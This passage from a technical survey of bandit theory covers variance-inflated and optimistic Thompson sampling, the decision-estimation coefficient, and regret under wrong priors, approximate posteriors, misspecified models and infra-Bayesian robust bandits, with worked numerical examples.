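One of their examples has only three actions. There are $3m$ weights, all equal to 1 in the true environment, but under the agent's prior they are independent standard normals. The first action gives a reward of 0. The second, $A'$, has features of $-1/\sqrt m$ on the first $m$ weights, so its mean reward is $-\sqrt m$. The third, $A$, has the same negative features and also $+1/\sqrt m$ on the other $2m$ weights, so its mean reward is $+\sqrt m$. With $m = 400$, the mean rewards are 0, $-20$ and $+20$.

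With probability $\tfrac14$ the agent tries $A'$ first. It receives about $-20$ and concludes that the first 400 weights are bad for both $A'$ and $A$. Its estimate for each action is now about $-10$. A posterior draw for $A$ has a standard deviation of 1.6, so it exceeds zero with probability of roughly one in eight billion. The agent therefore chooses the action that does nothing, which teaches it nothing, and loses 20 per round for billions of rounds. With $m = 25$, it would try $A$ again after about 18 rounds.

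The vector of ones has length $\sqrt{1200} \approx 34.6$, which is typical of a draw from this prior. Its direction is unusual because it gives $A'$ a reward of $-20$, while under the prior that reward typically lies between $-2$ and $2$. Environments this bad for $A'$ have a total prior probability that shrinks exponentially with $m$, so they add almost nothing to Bayesian regret. The factor $1/p$ from the conversion allows for large regret in such rare environments, and this example shows that it can actually occur.

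Hamidi and Bayati also built examples in which the agent's estimates go wrong because it overestimates the noise. Removing the noise altogether can cause this failure, even though the data are then better than the agent assumes. Their formula for the bias implies that overestimating the noise matters only with thousands of features, whereas the shifted weights are harmful with a few hundred.

Inflation restores optimism. The agent explores enough if, with at least some fixed probability, the best reward in its sampled environment is at least as high as the true best reward. For this to happen, the random part of the draw must make up for the estimation error in the direction of the best action. In $d$ dimensions, a random vector has only about $1/\sqrt d$ of its length in any given direction. If the estimation error points along the best action, the random part is too short in that direction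 by a factor of about $\sqrt d$.

An explicit bound in *A General Theory of the Stochastic Linear Bandit and Its Applications* (2020) contains both sides of the trade. If $\rho$ is the radius of the confidence region and $\iota$ the inflation, regret is at most proportional to

$$\frac{\rho'}{\sqrt{\Phi(-\rho/\iota)}}\,\sqrt{dT},$$

up to logarithms and a lower-order term. Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $\rho'$ grows with both $\rho$ and $\iota$. For $d = 50$ and $\rho = \sqrt{50}$, the factor $1/\sqrt{\Phi(-\rho/\iota)}$ is over a million without inflation ($\iota = 1$) and about 2.5 with $\iota = \rho$. The price is a larger $\rho'$, because wider draws lead to more exploration in every environment, including those that did not need it.

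In *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*, Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026) describe the same modification as a change to Bayes' rule. They temper the posterior by raising the likelihood of each observation to a power $\alpha < 1$, so that with $\alpha = 1/d$ it takes $d$ observations to move the agent as far as one did before. At this setting they prove a worst-case regret bound of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T\ln T$ for a wide range of priors and reward distributions, without requiring the posterior to be normal. They also prove a lower bound of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ when $\alpha$ is proportional to $1/d$. The extra $\sqrt d$ therefore results from tempering this much, and a better proof will not remove it.

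Many problems do not need full inflation. Hamidi and Bayati show that a constant amount is enough if the best action points in a sufficiently random direction and the posterior is about equally uncertain in all directions. They tested a rule that inflates fivefold when the second condition holds and fully when it does not. With 50 features and 100 random actions per round, its regret was much closer to ordinary Thompson sampling's than to the fully inflated version's. An upper confidence bound algorithm avoids the problem because it searches the confidence region for an optimistic hypothesis instead of relying on a random draw to produce one. Its worst-case regret is of order $d\sqrt T$ up to logarithms.

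### The minimax theorem

Bayesian bounds can still prove worst-case results, provided they hold for every prior. The link is a minimax theorem, which Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, state for finitely many decisions, bounded rewards and countably many possible outcomes:

$$\inf_{\text{algorithms}}\ \sup_{\theta}\ \mathrm{Reg}_T(\theta) \;=\; \sup_{\text{priors}}\ \inf_{\text{algorithms}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p}\big[\mathrm{Reg}_T(\theta)\big].$$

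The left side is minimax regret. On the right, someone first chooses the prior to make the problem as hard as possible, and the agent then picks the best algorithm for that prior. Choosing second can only help the agent, so the right side cannot be larger than the left. By the theorem, the two sides are equal.

In a single round with two arms, one arm pays 1 and the other pays 0. If the agent assigns probability $w$ to arm 1 being the one that pays 1, its best choice has Bayesian regret $\min(w, 1-w)$. This is largest at $w = \tfrac12$, so the right side is 0.5. An agent that flips a fair coin has an expected regret of 0.5 in both environments, so the left side is also 0.5.

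Theorists use this to prove that good algorithms exist. Lattimore and Szepesvári showed that Thompson sampling has Bayesian regret of at most $\sqrt{2KT}$ for every prior over $K$-armed bandits. Therefore some algorithm has regret of at most $\sqrt{2KT}$ in every such bandit. The same reasoning applies to the 2026 minimax result for PSRL, which also holds for every prior.

The theorem doesn't identify the algorithm that achieves the worst-case guarantee. Each Bayesian bound applies to an agent with the correct prior, so the algorithm changes with the prior, but a worst-case guarantee requires one algorithm for all environments. Finding the hardest prior is itself a large optimization problem, and its solution generally changes with the horizon.

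Many algorithms can be Bayes-optimal for the hardest prior, but only some of them keep regret within the minimax value in every environment. In the one-round example, the hardest prior is uniform, and "always pull arm 1" is Bayes-optimal for it because every choice has a Bayesian regret of 0.5. Yet this algorithm has a regret of 0 in one environment and 1 in the other, and 1 is twice the minimax value. Thompson sampling achieves the minimax value here because it picks each arm with probability 0.5, but it isn't even Bayes-optimal in general.

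### Adding optimism to the posterior

Zhang's approach was to change the posterior so that it favours hypotheses that promise high rewards. In *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the agent draws from a distribution that, without contextual features, has the form

$$p_t(\theta) \propto p(\theta)\,\exp\Big(\sum_{s<t}\big[-\eta\,(r_\theta(A_s) - R_s)^2 + \lambda\min\{b,\ \max_a r_\theta(a)\}\big]\Big).$$

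The squared term penalizes hypotheses that fit the observed rewards badly. The other term adds a bonus of $\lambda$ times the best reward the hypothesis predicts, capped at $b$. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the standard version.

The bonus helps most in problems like Liu and Li's. Suppose the agent knows that arm 2 succeeds half the time. Arm 1 actually succeeds 60% of the time, but the agent assigns that rate a prior probability of only $p = 10^{-6}$ and puts the remaining probability on a rate of 40%. Ordinary Thompson sampling first pulls arm 1 after a million rounds on average. With $\lambda = 0.01$, each round multiplies the odds of the 60% hypothesis by $e^{0.001}$ even if the agent only pulls arm 2, so the odds are even after at most about 13,800 such rounds. The bonus therefore reduces the growth of the wait from $1/p$ to $\ln(1/p)$.

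This increases the agent's regret if arm 1 is worse. The bonus keeps raising the odds, and only pulls of arm 1 lower them. With $\eta = 1$, the two effects balance when the agent pulls arm 1 in 2.5% of rounds, which adds 0.0025 to the regret per round indefinitely. Hence $\lambda$ has to shrink as the horizon grows. With $\lambda$ of order $1/\sqrt T$, the total regret added in this environment is of order $\sqrt T$. Jaiswal and colleagues credit Zhang's method with worst-case bounds at the optimal rate for linear bandits, so optimism in the posterior avoids the extra $\sqrt d$ that inflation brings.

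Neu, Papini and Schwartz (2024), in *Optimistic Information-Directed Sampling*, combined an optimistic posterior with IDS. The agent computes its expected regret and information gain under this adjusted posterior and minimizes their ratio as before. In their later work on sparse linear bandits, Schwartz and colleagues changed the bonus. Zhang's version rewards a hypothesis for promising high rewards, even if every arm is equally good under it and the agent could not be making a mistake. Theirs rewards it for implying that the agent's past actions were poor:

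$$\lambda_t\sum_{s=1}^{t}\Big(\max_a r_\theta(a) - r_\theta(A_s)\Big).$$

They then bound true regret by twice the regret the agent expects under its optimistic posterior, minus a multiple of its information gain, plus a term of order $s\ln(dT/s)/\lambda$ for finding the truth among the possible sets of $s$ relevant features. The agent can calculate the first two terms from its own beliefs. This bound replaces the posterior-sampling identity, which let the Bayesian proofs treat the regret the agent expects as its true regret. The constants are large. With 5 relevant features out of 10,000 and 100,000 rounds, the explicit bound is at least 650,000, more than three times the largest possible regret.

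In an MDP, an optimistic variant of PSRL can draw several models at the start of each episode and follow the policy with the highest value in any of them. If one draw is optimistic with probability 0.16, the best of ten independent draws is optimistic with probability 0.82. More draws make the agent less likely to neglect a good policy, but they also make it try more policies that look good only by chance.

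### The decision-estimation coefficient

Foster and colleagues dispense with the prior and let the agent work from a single best guess $\overline M$ about the environment. Let $\mathcal M$ be the class of models it considers possible, $r_M(\pi)$ the mean reward of decision $\pi$ under model $M$, and $\pi_M$ the best decision under $M$. The decision-estimation coefficient is

$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal M, \overline M) = \inf_{p}\ \sup_{M\in\mathcal M}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim p}\Big[r_M(\pi_M) - r_M(\pi) - \gamma\, D_H^2\big(M(\pi), \overline M(\pi)\big)\Big],$$

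where $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance between the observations that the two models predict. The agent picks a distribution $p$ over decisions. An opponent then picks the true model to maximize regret, but pays a penalty of $\gamma$ for each unit by which the observations would contradict the agent's guess. If the coefficient is small, the agent can lose much in a round only when the observation is likely to correct its guess.

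Take again an arm 2 that succeeds half the time and an arm 1 that succeeds either 60% or 40% of the time, with 40% as the current guess. If the agent pulls arm 1 with probability $q$, its expected regret is $0.1q$ when the guess is right. When the guess is wrong, the regret is $0.1(1-q)$ and the penalty is $0.040\,\gamma q$. The best $q$ makes the two cases equal:

$$q = \frac{0.1}{0.2 + 0.040\,\gamma}.$$

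The agent pulls arm 1 about 17% of the time when $\gamma = 10$ and about 2.4% of the time when $\gamma = 100$. It never computes how probable the better hypothesis is, so it explores even when that hypothesis has a very low prior probability.

The resulting algorithm, Estimation-to-Decisions, repeats these steps:

1. Estimate the model from all the data so far, by any method.
2. Solve for the distribution $p$ that attains the coefficient at that estimate.
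3. Draw a decision from $p$ and record the result.

By the definition of the coefficient, expected regret in each round is at most $\mathrm{dec}_\gamma$ plus $\gamma$ times the squared estimation error. Total regret over $T$ rounds is therefore at most $\mathrm{dec}_\gamma T$ plus $\gamma$ times the total error. With $N$ models, some estimators have total error of order $\ln N$. For $K$ independent arms, the coefficient is of order $K/\gamma$, and the best choice of $\gamma$ gives regret of order $\sqrt{KT\ln N}$. With ten arms, 1,000 models and 10,000 rounds, this is about 830 before constants, compared with 339,000 from the conversion from Bayesian regret. Moving to the worst case multiplies the bound by $\sqrt{\ln N}$ with this method, compared with $N$ when the conversion is done by division.

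Foster and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better than a local version of the coefficient allows. This lower bound has the right rate for ordinary bandits and, apart from logarithmic factors and the dependence on episode length, for MDPs with finitely many states. In linear bandits it is only $\sqrt{dT}$, while the true rate is $d\sqrt T$. In the upper bound, the estimation term can be too large when the class of models is much richer than the decision requires. Xu and Zeevi (2023) point out in *Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning* that the algorithm can miss the optimal rate for this reason even in a multi-armed bandit.

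In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, Foster and Rakhlin (2023) consider the theory essentially complete for contextual bandits, where companies have deployed a related algorithm called SquareCB. They describe long-horizon reinforcement learning as the current frontier. They assume realizability throughout.

The coefficient is close kin to the information ratio. If an agent's expected regret is $\Delta$, its information gain is $g$ and the ratio is $\Gamma$, then

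$$\Delta - \gamma g = \sqrt{\Gamma g} - \gamma g \le \frac{\Gamma}{4\gamma}$$

for every value of $g$. A bounded ratio therefore limits regret minus a charge for information. Foster and colleagues measure information by Hellinger distance from a guess and take the maximum over models, where the Bayesian analysis averages.

### Inventing a belief each round

Xu and Zeevi keep Bayes' rule but give up the idea that the agent's belief describes what it knows. In every round, the agent constructs a belief $\nu$ about the environment $M$ and the best arm $A^*$, chosen to make the next round as difficult as possible. Let $q$ be a reference distribution over arms, $p$ the distribution from which the agent draws its arm $A$, and $O$ the observation. The belief maximizes what they call the algorithmic information ratio, which despite its name is a difference:

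$$\mathrm{AIR}_{q,\eta}(p,\nu) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r_M(A^*) - r_M(A) - \tfrac1\eta\, D\big(\nu(A^* \in\cdot \mid A, O)\,\big\|\,q\big)\Big].$$

A belief is difficult when its expected regret is high, the observation provides little information, and its distribution over the best arm is close to $q$. After the observation, the agent updates $\nu$ by Bayes' rule and keeps only the posterior over the best arm, which becomes the next $q$.

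Xu and Zeevi give two ways to choose $p$. "Adaptive posterior sampling" sets $p = q$, as Thompson sampling does. "Adaptive minimax sampling" chooses the $p$ that does best against the most difficult belief.

The regret bound holds in every environment because $\nu$ is already the maximum. Shifting it slightly towards the true environment, with some fixed arm $a$ as the benchmark, cannot increase the objective. Written out, this means that expected regret against $a$ in round $t$ is at most the value of AIR plus $\tfrac1\eta$ times the expected change in $\ln q_t(a)$. These changes telescope. Their sum is at most $\ln(1/q_1(a))$, which is $\ln K$ for a uniform start, so

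$$\mathrm{Reg}_T \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \sum_{t=1}^T \mathrm{AIR}_t.$$

By the inequality that links regret and information above, AIR is at most $\eta\Gamma/4$. For adaptive minimax sampling, $\Gamma$ is at most the largest ratio of IDS over all beliefs, and so at most $K/2$. The best $\eta$ then gives

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\,KT\ln K},$$

or 339 for ten arms and 10,000 rounds. (Xu and Zeevi print half of this value, but the two terms in their proof add up to the whole.) This is the same number as the Bayesian bound for Thompson sampling when every arm is equally likely to be best, and now it holds in each environment. It also holds if the rewards change from round to round, provided the comparison is with the best single arm over the whole run.

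The agent can still use prior knowledge by starting from a non-uniform $q_1$. If $q_1$ puts 0.9 on a favourite arm and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, with the same $\eta$, the regret bound is 177 when the favourite is the best arm and 501 when it is not. Averaged over the same prior, this is about 209, which is higher than Thompson sampling's Bayesian bound of 165. But the bound of 165 allows a regret of up to 1,650 when the favourite is not best, compared with 501 here.

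In Xu and Zeevi's simulations with Bernoulli arms, a simplified version of adaptive posterior sampling had lower regret than UCB and about the same regret as Thompson sampling when success rates were fixed. It did better than Thompson sampling when the rates changed. The agent has to solve an optimization problem in every round, which is manageable for Bernoulli arms but can be much harder with many related actions.

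The guarantees differ in what they average over and in whether anyone has to get the prior right:

| Guarantee | What is averaged | What is assumed | Who must know the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling, IDS or PSRL | Environments, observations and the agent's random choices | Nature draws the truth from the agent's prior; exact posterior | The agent |
| Conversion, $B/p$ | Observations and random choices | The same, and a truth with prior probability $p > 0$ | The agent, and the analyst needs a lower limit on $p$ |
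| Thompson sampling with a fixed uniform prior | Observations and random choices | Independent Bernoulli arms | Nobody |
| Thompson sampling with an inflated posterior | Observations and random choices | Linear mean rewards; limits on the weights and noise | Nobody |
| Minimax theorem | Observations and random choices | A Bayesian bound for every prior | Nobody, but there is no explicit algorithm |
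| Feel-Good Thompson sampling and optimistic IDS | Observations and random choices | Truth among the hypotheses; a well-chosen $\lambda$ | Nobody, but low prior weight near the truth raises the bound |
| Estimation-to-Decisions | Random choices, and observations through the estimation error | Truth among the models; an accurate estimator | Nobody |
| Adaptive minimax sampling | Observations and random choices | A known class of models; the environment may change | Nobody |

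## A wrong prior, or a truth outside it

Most guarantees for Thompson sampling assume that the agent starts with the right prior, samples from the exact posterior and has the true environment among its hypotheses. Each assumption can fail on its own, with different effects. If the prior has the wrong weights, data usually correct them in time. If the posterior is only approximate, the same error can recur in every round. If no hypothesis is true, the agent may switch between false hypotheses forever or become certain of one.

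### A prior with the wrong weights

Suppose nature draws the environment from a prior $p$, but the agent uses a different prior $q$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total variation distance between them, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Simchowitz and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, bound the reward that Thompson sampling loses by using $q$ instead of $p$. For rewards between 0 and 1, the loss over $T$ rounds is at most of order $\varepsilon T^2$. A short argument explains the square:

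1. Fix a way of acting. The history depends on the environment but not on anyone's prior, so the two joint distributions of environment and history are still only $\varepsilon$ apart.
2. The posteriors that $p$ and $q$ lead to after the same history therefore differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ on average. One $\varepsilon$ comes from the joint distributions and the other from the probabilities of the history itself.
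3. Run two agents side by side, one with each prior, and match their random draws as closely as possible. While their histories agree, they choose different arms with probability at most $2\varepsilon$ per round, so by round $t$ they have separated with probability at most $2\varepsilon t$.
4. Once separated, they can differ by one unit of reward per round. Summing $2\varepsilon t$ over $T$ rounds gives $\varepsilon T(T+1)$.

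No agent can lose more than $T$, so this bound is vacuous once $\varepsilon(T+1)$ reaches 1. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that happens after 99 rounds. At 10,000 rounds, the two priors would have to agree to within 0.0001 for the bound to be informative. The bound is more useful for short tasks. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 50 rounds, the wrong prior reduces expected reward by at most 2.6.

Over long runs, a simpler comparison gives a better bound. Regret in any environment lies between 0 and $T$, so replacing $q$ by $p$ changes the average regret by at most $\varepsilon T$. If $B$ is the agent's Bayesian regret bound under its own prior, its regret averaged over the true prior is at most $B + \varepsilon T$. With ten arms, a uniform prior over the best one, 10,000 rounds and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is $339 + 100 = 439$, while the quadratic bound is about a million. The quadratic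 bound, however, compares the agent with a correctly informed one, whose regret may be far below 339.

Total variation also doesn't account for which environments the agent underrates. In the earlier ten-arm example, the agent gave its favourite arm probability 0.9 and had a regret bound of 165. If the favourite is really the best arm in only 80% of such problems, the distance is 0.1 and the bound becomes $165 + 1{,}000 = 1{,}165$. But the agent gave the environments where another arm is best half their true weight, so its average regret is at most $2 \times 165 = 330$. In general, if the true prior never gives an environment more than $c$ times the weight that the agent gives it, regret is at most $cB$. This bound is useless if the agent gives zero weight to an environment that can occur.

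### A posterior that is only approximate

For most realistic models, the agent cannot sample from the exact posterior. Instead, it approximates the posterior with a random walk that it stops early, or with variational inference, which picks the closest distribution from a convenient family. In *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) proved that when the agent samples from an approximation $Q_t$ instead of the posterior $\Pi_t$, even a small constant error can make regret grow in proportion to $T$.

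Suppose an agent using approximate Thompson sampling knows that arm 1 succeeds half the time. Arm 2 succeeds either 70% or 30% of the time, and the exact posterior gives the 70% hypothesis a probability of 0.01. If the approximation rounds this to zero, the agent never pulls arm 2. It gets no new evidence about arm 2, so the exact posterior stays at 0.01 and the approximation error stays small forever. But if arm 2 does succeed 70% of the time, the agent loses 0.2 in expected reward every round. Exact Thompson sampling would pull arm 2 after about a hundred rounds on average and start learning its success rate.

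An approximation can also explore too much. If arm 2 succeeds only 30% of the time and the agent keeps pulling it, the exact posterior probability of the 70% hypothesis falls towards zero. An approximation that never puts this probability below 0.01 makes the agent pull arm 2 once every hundred rounds, which adds 0.002 to the regret per round. That is 20 over 10,000 rounds and 2,000 over a million.

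How the agent measures the error determines which failure it can miss. In the first example, the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(Q\,\|\,\Pi)$ is only 0.010, while $D(\Pi\,\|\,Q)$ is infinite. In the second, as the exact probability approaches zero, $D(\Pi\,\|\,Q)$ approaches 0.010 and $D(Q\,\|\,\Pi)$ grows without limit. Standard variational inference minimises $D(Q\,\|\,\Pi)$, so dropping an unlikely hypothesis barely increases its objective. Phan and colleagues used the α-divergence, a family of measures that includes both directions as special cases, and found failures of one kind or the other across the family.

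When the error measure rules out excessive exploration, a simple remedy for too little exploration is to pull a random arm now and then, at a rate that falls over time. In the first example, these pulls would eventually make the exact posterior nearly certain that arm 2 is better. An approximation that still ignored this hypothesis would then have a very large $D(Q\,\|\,\Pi)$, so any limit on that divergence forces the approximation to shift toward the hypothesis. Random pulls do not help an agent that already explores too much.

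### Two models, both wrong

A more accurate sampler or a better choice of weights cannot help if every hypothesis is false. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) classifies what Thompson sampling does in the smallest case, with two arms and two models. Each arm's reward is normal with variance 1. Under model $M_1$ the mean rewards are $(1, 0)$, so arm 1 is best, and under model $M_2$ they are $(0, 1)$, so arm 2 is best. The true means are $(g_1, g_2)$, which neither model matches.

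If $p_t$ is the posterior probability of $M_1$, the log-odds are $L_t = \ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$. By Bayes' rule, each reward adds the logarithm of the ratio between the probability densities that the two models give it. For these models, a reward of $R$ changes the log-odds by $R - \tfrac12$ if it came from arm 1 and by $\tfrac12 - R$ if it came from arm 2. The average changes, or drifts, are

$$\delta_1 = g_1 - \tfrac12, \qquad \delta_2 = \tfrac12 - g_2.$$

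A positive drift means that data from that arm favour $M_1$ on average, because its prediction for the arm is closer to the truth. Thompson sampling pulls arm 1 with probability $p_t$, so the expected change in a round is $p_t\delta_1 + (1-p_t)\delta_2$. The signs of the two drifts determine what happens in the long run:

| True means | $\delta_1$ | $\delta_2$ | Long-run belief | Regret per round |
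|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.1) | +0.2 | +0.4 | Certain of $M_1$ | 0 |
| (0.3, 0.1) | −0.2 | +0.4 | Never settles | 0.067 |
| (0.7, 0.9) | +0.2 | −0.4 | Certain of $M_1$ or of $M_2$ | 0.2 or 0 |

With true means of $(0.3, 0.1)$, each model loses support when the agent follows it. Arm 1's average reward is 0.3, which is closer to the 0 that $M_2$ predicts than to the 1 that $M_1$ predicts. Arm 2's is 0.1, which is closer to the 0 that $M_1$ predicts. Whenever the agent becomes confident in one model, it mostly pulls the arm that is best under that model, and the rewards shift its belief back towards the other model. Dai and colleagues call this case self-defeating and prove that the distribution of the agent's belief converges to a fixed distribution spread over the whole interval from 0 to 1.

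The frequency of each arm follows from the drifts. In the long run the log-odds have no trend, so the average drift must be zero. If the agent pulls arm 1 in a fraction $x$ of rounds,

$$-0.2\,x + 0.4\,(1-x) = 0, \qquad x = \tfrac23.$$

The agent pulls the worse arm a third of the time and loses 0.2 each time, so it loses about 0.067 per round on average, forever. Its records soon show that arm 1 averages 0.3 and arm 2 averages 0.1, but none of the hypotheses it considers lets it act on this.

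The agent is often strongly confident in one model or the other. If we approximate the log-odds by a continuous-time diffusion with the same drift and variance, the long-run belief in $M_1$ has a $\mathrm{Beta}(0.8, 0.4)$ distribution. Under this approximation, the agent is more than 90% sure of $M_1$ about 36% of the time and more than 90% sure of $M_2$ about 7% of the time. Its strong confidence is therefore poor evidence that it has found a good model.

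With true means of $(0.7, 0.9)$, the feedback is reversed. Pulling arm 1 favours $M_1$, because the arm's mean reward is closer to 1 than to 0, and pulling arm 2 favours $M_2$ for the same reason. The agent eventually becomes certain of one model and stops pulling the other arm. If it settles on $M_1$, it loses 0.2 in every round and continues to believe that arm 2 gives no reward. By the diffusion approximation, this happens with probability 0.30 if the agent starts with equal weights, and 0.64 if it starts with 0.9 on $M_1$. The prior's influence never fades, because the data the agent collects depend on its initial beliefs and on chance in the early rounds.

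Economists call such an outcome a Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which the agent's action is the best one under its beliefs, and its beliefs fit the data from that action as well as any hypothesis it considers. In the self-defeating case, no action meets both conditions. Dai and colleagues note that the signs of the drifts depend on the truth and the models rather than on the rule for choosing arms, and that the same broad regimes arise under other posterior-based rules.

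The zero regret that Dai and colleagues list for the regime in the first row depends on the more accurate model recommending the better arm. In that row, one model predicts both arms better, so the agent becomes certain of it, and that model also recommends the better arm. But a model can be more accurate about both arms and still rank them wrongly. Suppose one model predicts $(3, 2)$, the other predicts $(0, 1)$ and the true means are $(1.6, 2.0)$. The first model is more accurate for both arms, with drifts of +0.3 and +0.5, so the agent becomes certain of it and pulls arm 1, with a regret of 0.4 per round.

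### Misjudged demand

The main application is to a monopolist who sets prices while learning about demand. True demand at price $x$ is $\omega - \beta x$ plus noise. The monopolist is unsure of the intercept $\omega$ and has a fixed but wrong belief about the slope $\beta$, which measures how strongly customers respond to price.

For example, suppose the firm believes that the slope is 1 and the intercept is either 12 or 8. The prices that maximise revenue under these two models are 6 and 4. The true slope is 1.5 and the true intercept is 12.5. At a price of 6, the models predict demand of 6 and 2, and true demand averages 3.5, which favours the low-demand model. At a price of 4, they predict 8 and 4, and true demand averages 6.5, which favours the high-demand model. With noise of variance 1, the log-odds of the high-demand model drift by −2 per period at a price of 6 and by +2 at a price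 of 4, so the firm charges each price half the time. Average revenue is 21 at a price of 6 and 26 at a price of 4, so regret is 2.5 per period compared with always charging 4.

Demand never changes, though an observer might attribute these price changes to shifts in it. A firm that underestimates how sensitive its customers are to price can end up in this cycle. One that overestimates their sensitivity can't cycle between the two prices, but it may settle permanently on the wrong one.

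With more than two models, the agent's belief can keep shifting among all of them, or some can drop out until the agent is certain of one or keeps shifting among a few. Dai and colleagues give sufficient conditions for each outcome. They also show that when the models err in roughly symmetric ways, permanent shifting among all of them becomes harder to sustain as their number grows. With large classes, the agent should therefore more often become certain of one model or keep shifting among a few, though neither outcome guarantees low regret.

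In the two-armed examples, the agent could find the better arm in every row of the table by discarding its models and estimating each arm separately. This does not work when there are infinitely many arms, or more arms than rounds, because the agent needs assumptions about how the arms are related.

### Hypotheses that specify only part of the environment

The infra-Bayesian approach, which comes out of work on AI alignment, lets a hypothesis leave some things open. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, assigns each arm a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. The hypothesis is true if the real distribution always lies in the set for the arm the agent pulls. Later papers call the same setting "robust bandits". A round has four steps:

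1. The agent pulls an arm $a$.
2. Nature picks any distribution $P$ from the true hypothesis's set $h(a)$. Its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far.
3. The agent observes an outcome $y$ drawn from $P$.
4. It receives the reward $r(a, y)$, where $r$ is a known function.

The guaranteed value of an arm is its expected reward under the worst distribution in its set. Regret is measured against the arm with the best guarantee:

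$$v_h(a) = \min_{P \in h(a)} \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[r(a,y)], \qquad \mathrm{Reg}^{\text{rob}}_T(h) = T\max_a v_h(a) - \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^T r(A_t, y_t).$$

This robust regret is weaker than the regret used so far, because the benchmark is a guaranteed reward rather than the best arm's actual reward. It can be negative if the actual rewards are higher than in the worst case.

Several hypotheses can be true at once. Suppose rewards are bounded and each hypothesis has the form "arm $a$ has mean reward at least $c$", with $c$ in steps of 0.1. If the true means are $(0.3, 0.1)$, the hypotheses that arm 1 has mean reward at least 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 are all true. An agent with low robust regret for every hypothesis must average nearly 0.3 per round, because that is the highest reward guaranteed by a true hypothesis. With means of $(0.7, 0.9)$, it must average nearly 0.9. The agent with two false models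 failed to achieve these rewards.

The choice of hypotheses still matters. "Each arm gives a reward between 0 and 1" is always true, but it guarantees a reward of only 0, so any agent has zero or negative regret against it. If the only true hypothesis in the class guarantees a reward of 0.2, an agent can meet that target while ignoring an arm that gives 0.9. The approach assumes that some hypothesis is both true and informative enough to be useful, which is weaker than assuming that some hypothesis describes the environment completely.

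With a modest number of arms, existing methods for rewards that change already achieve low robust regret. But their bounds grow with the number of arms, so Kosoy focuses on infinite sets of arms with linear structure. In one of her examples, a city sets its traffic lights every day. Residents of one district drive to the beach or the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. The average total number of leisure trips is constant but unknown, while the split between beach and cinema varies with the weather, the films and perhaps the lights themselves. Each hypothesis specifies the average total and the average traffic on the third road, but not the split. The guaranteed value of a setting is then its value if all the leisure traffic goes to whichever junction has the longer expected wait.

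### Optimism instead of sampling

Thompson sampling has no direct counterpart here. Bayes' rule requires the probability that each hypothesis assigned to the observation, but a hypothesis that is a set of distributions gives only a range of probabilities. Suppose one hypothesis sets an arm's success probability at 0.5, and another only bounds it between 0.2 and 0.8. A success could multiply the odds of the second hypothesis by anything from 0.4 to 1.6, and ten successes in a row by anything from 0.0001 to 110. The data do not determine a single posterior unless the agent adds a rule for choosing within the range. The posterior-sampling identity also fails, because nature's true behaviour is not a draw from any distribution the agent holds.

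Kosoy therefore uses an optimistic algorithm called IUCB, for "imprecise UCB", which keeps a set of hypotheses that are still plausible:

1. Choose the plausible hypothesis with the highest guaranteed value.
2. Pull its best arm repeatedly and keep track of the average outcome.
3. Stop once the average is precise enough to shrink the plausible set substantially in some direction.
4. Remove the hypotheses that the average contradicts, and start again.

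As with UCRL2, the chosen guarantee is very likely at least as high as the true one. If the outcomes are consistent with the chosen hypothesis, the agent is earning at least that guarantee and has no robust regret; otherwise, it can rule the hypothesis out. The agent never needs to predict what nature will do within the limits.

The regret bound requires each hypothesis to restrict the average outcome through linear equations, which depend linearly on a list of $Z$ unknown parameters. If there are $W$ equations for each arm, robust regret is of order

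$$\frac{\kappa}{s}\,Z^2\,W^{5/6}\sqrt{T},$$

up to logarithms and a lower-order term. Here $\kappa$ measures how unevenly the arms respond to the parameters. The number $s$ is at most 1 and plays the role of the sine of the angle at which the equations cut the boundary of the set of possible outcomes. When $s$ is small, outcomes that are nearly possible under a hypothesis may lie far from any that it allows, so a small error in the estimate can greatly change the guarantee. If the hypotheses are separated by a positive gap, regret grows only as $\ln T$.

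These quantities reflect the difficulty of the problem, not just the method of proof. Kosoy constructs problems with $s$ of order $1/T$ in which every algorithm has regret of at least order $T^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$, where $D$ is the dimension of the set of arms. The exponent is $\tfrac13$ for $D = 4$ and about 0.98 for $D = 100$. In the limit, the hypotheses in these problems turn from equations into inequalities. Statements such as "at least 0.3" are therefore harmless for a few arms but can make learning very slow in high dimensions.

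The constants in the upper bound are large. One of Kosoy's examples has three possible outcomes, one of which gives a reward of 1, and a single unknown angle. With the parameter settings in her theorem, the bound falls below one unit of reward per round only after more than 100 million rounds.

### A betting market in place of Bayes' rule

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend the setting well beyond linear bandits, for example to episodes with states. Their algorithm follows the Estimation-to-Decisions method, which estimates a model and then balances regret against the chance of correcting the estimate. Each hypothesis allows a set of distributions, so the comparison is one-sided, and a hypothesis conflicts with the estimate only to the extent that the estimate lies outside that hypothesis's set.

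The estimate comes from a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some wealth. In each round, the algorithm sets a single forecast so that total wealth stays the same whatever the outcome. Bettors whose hypotheses rule out that forecast bet against it, and the algorithm updates their wealth after the outcome.

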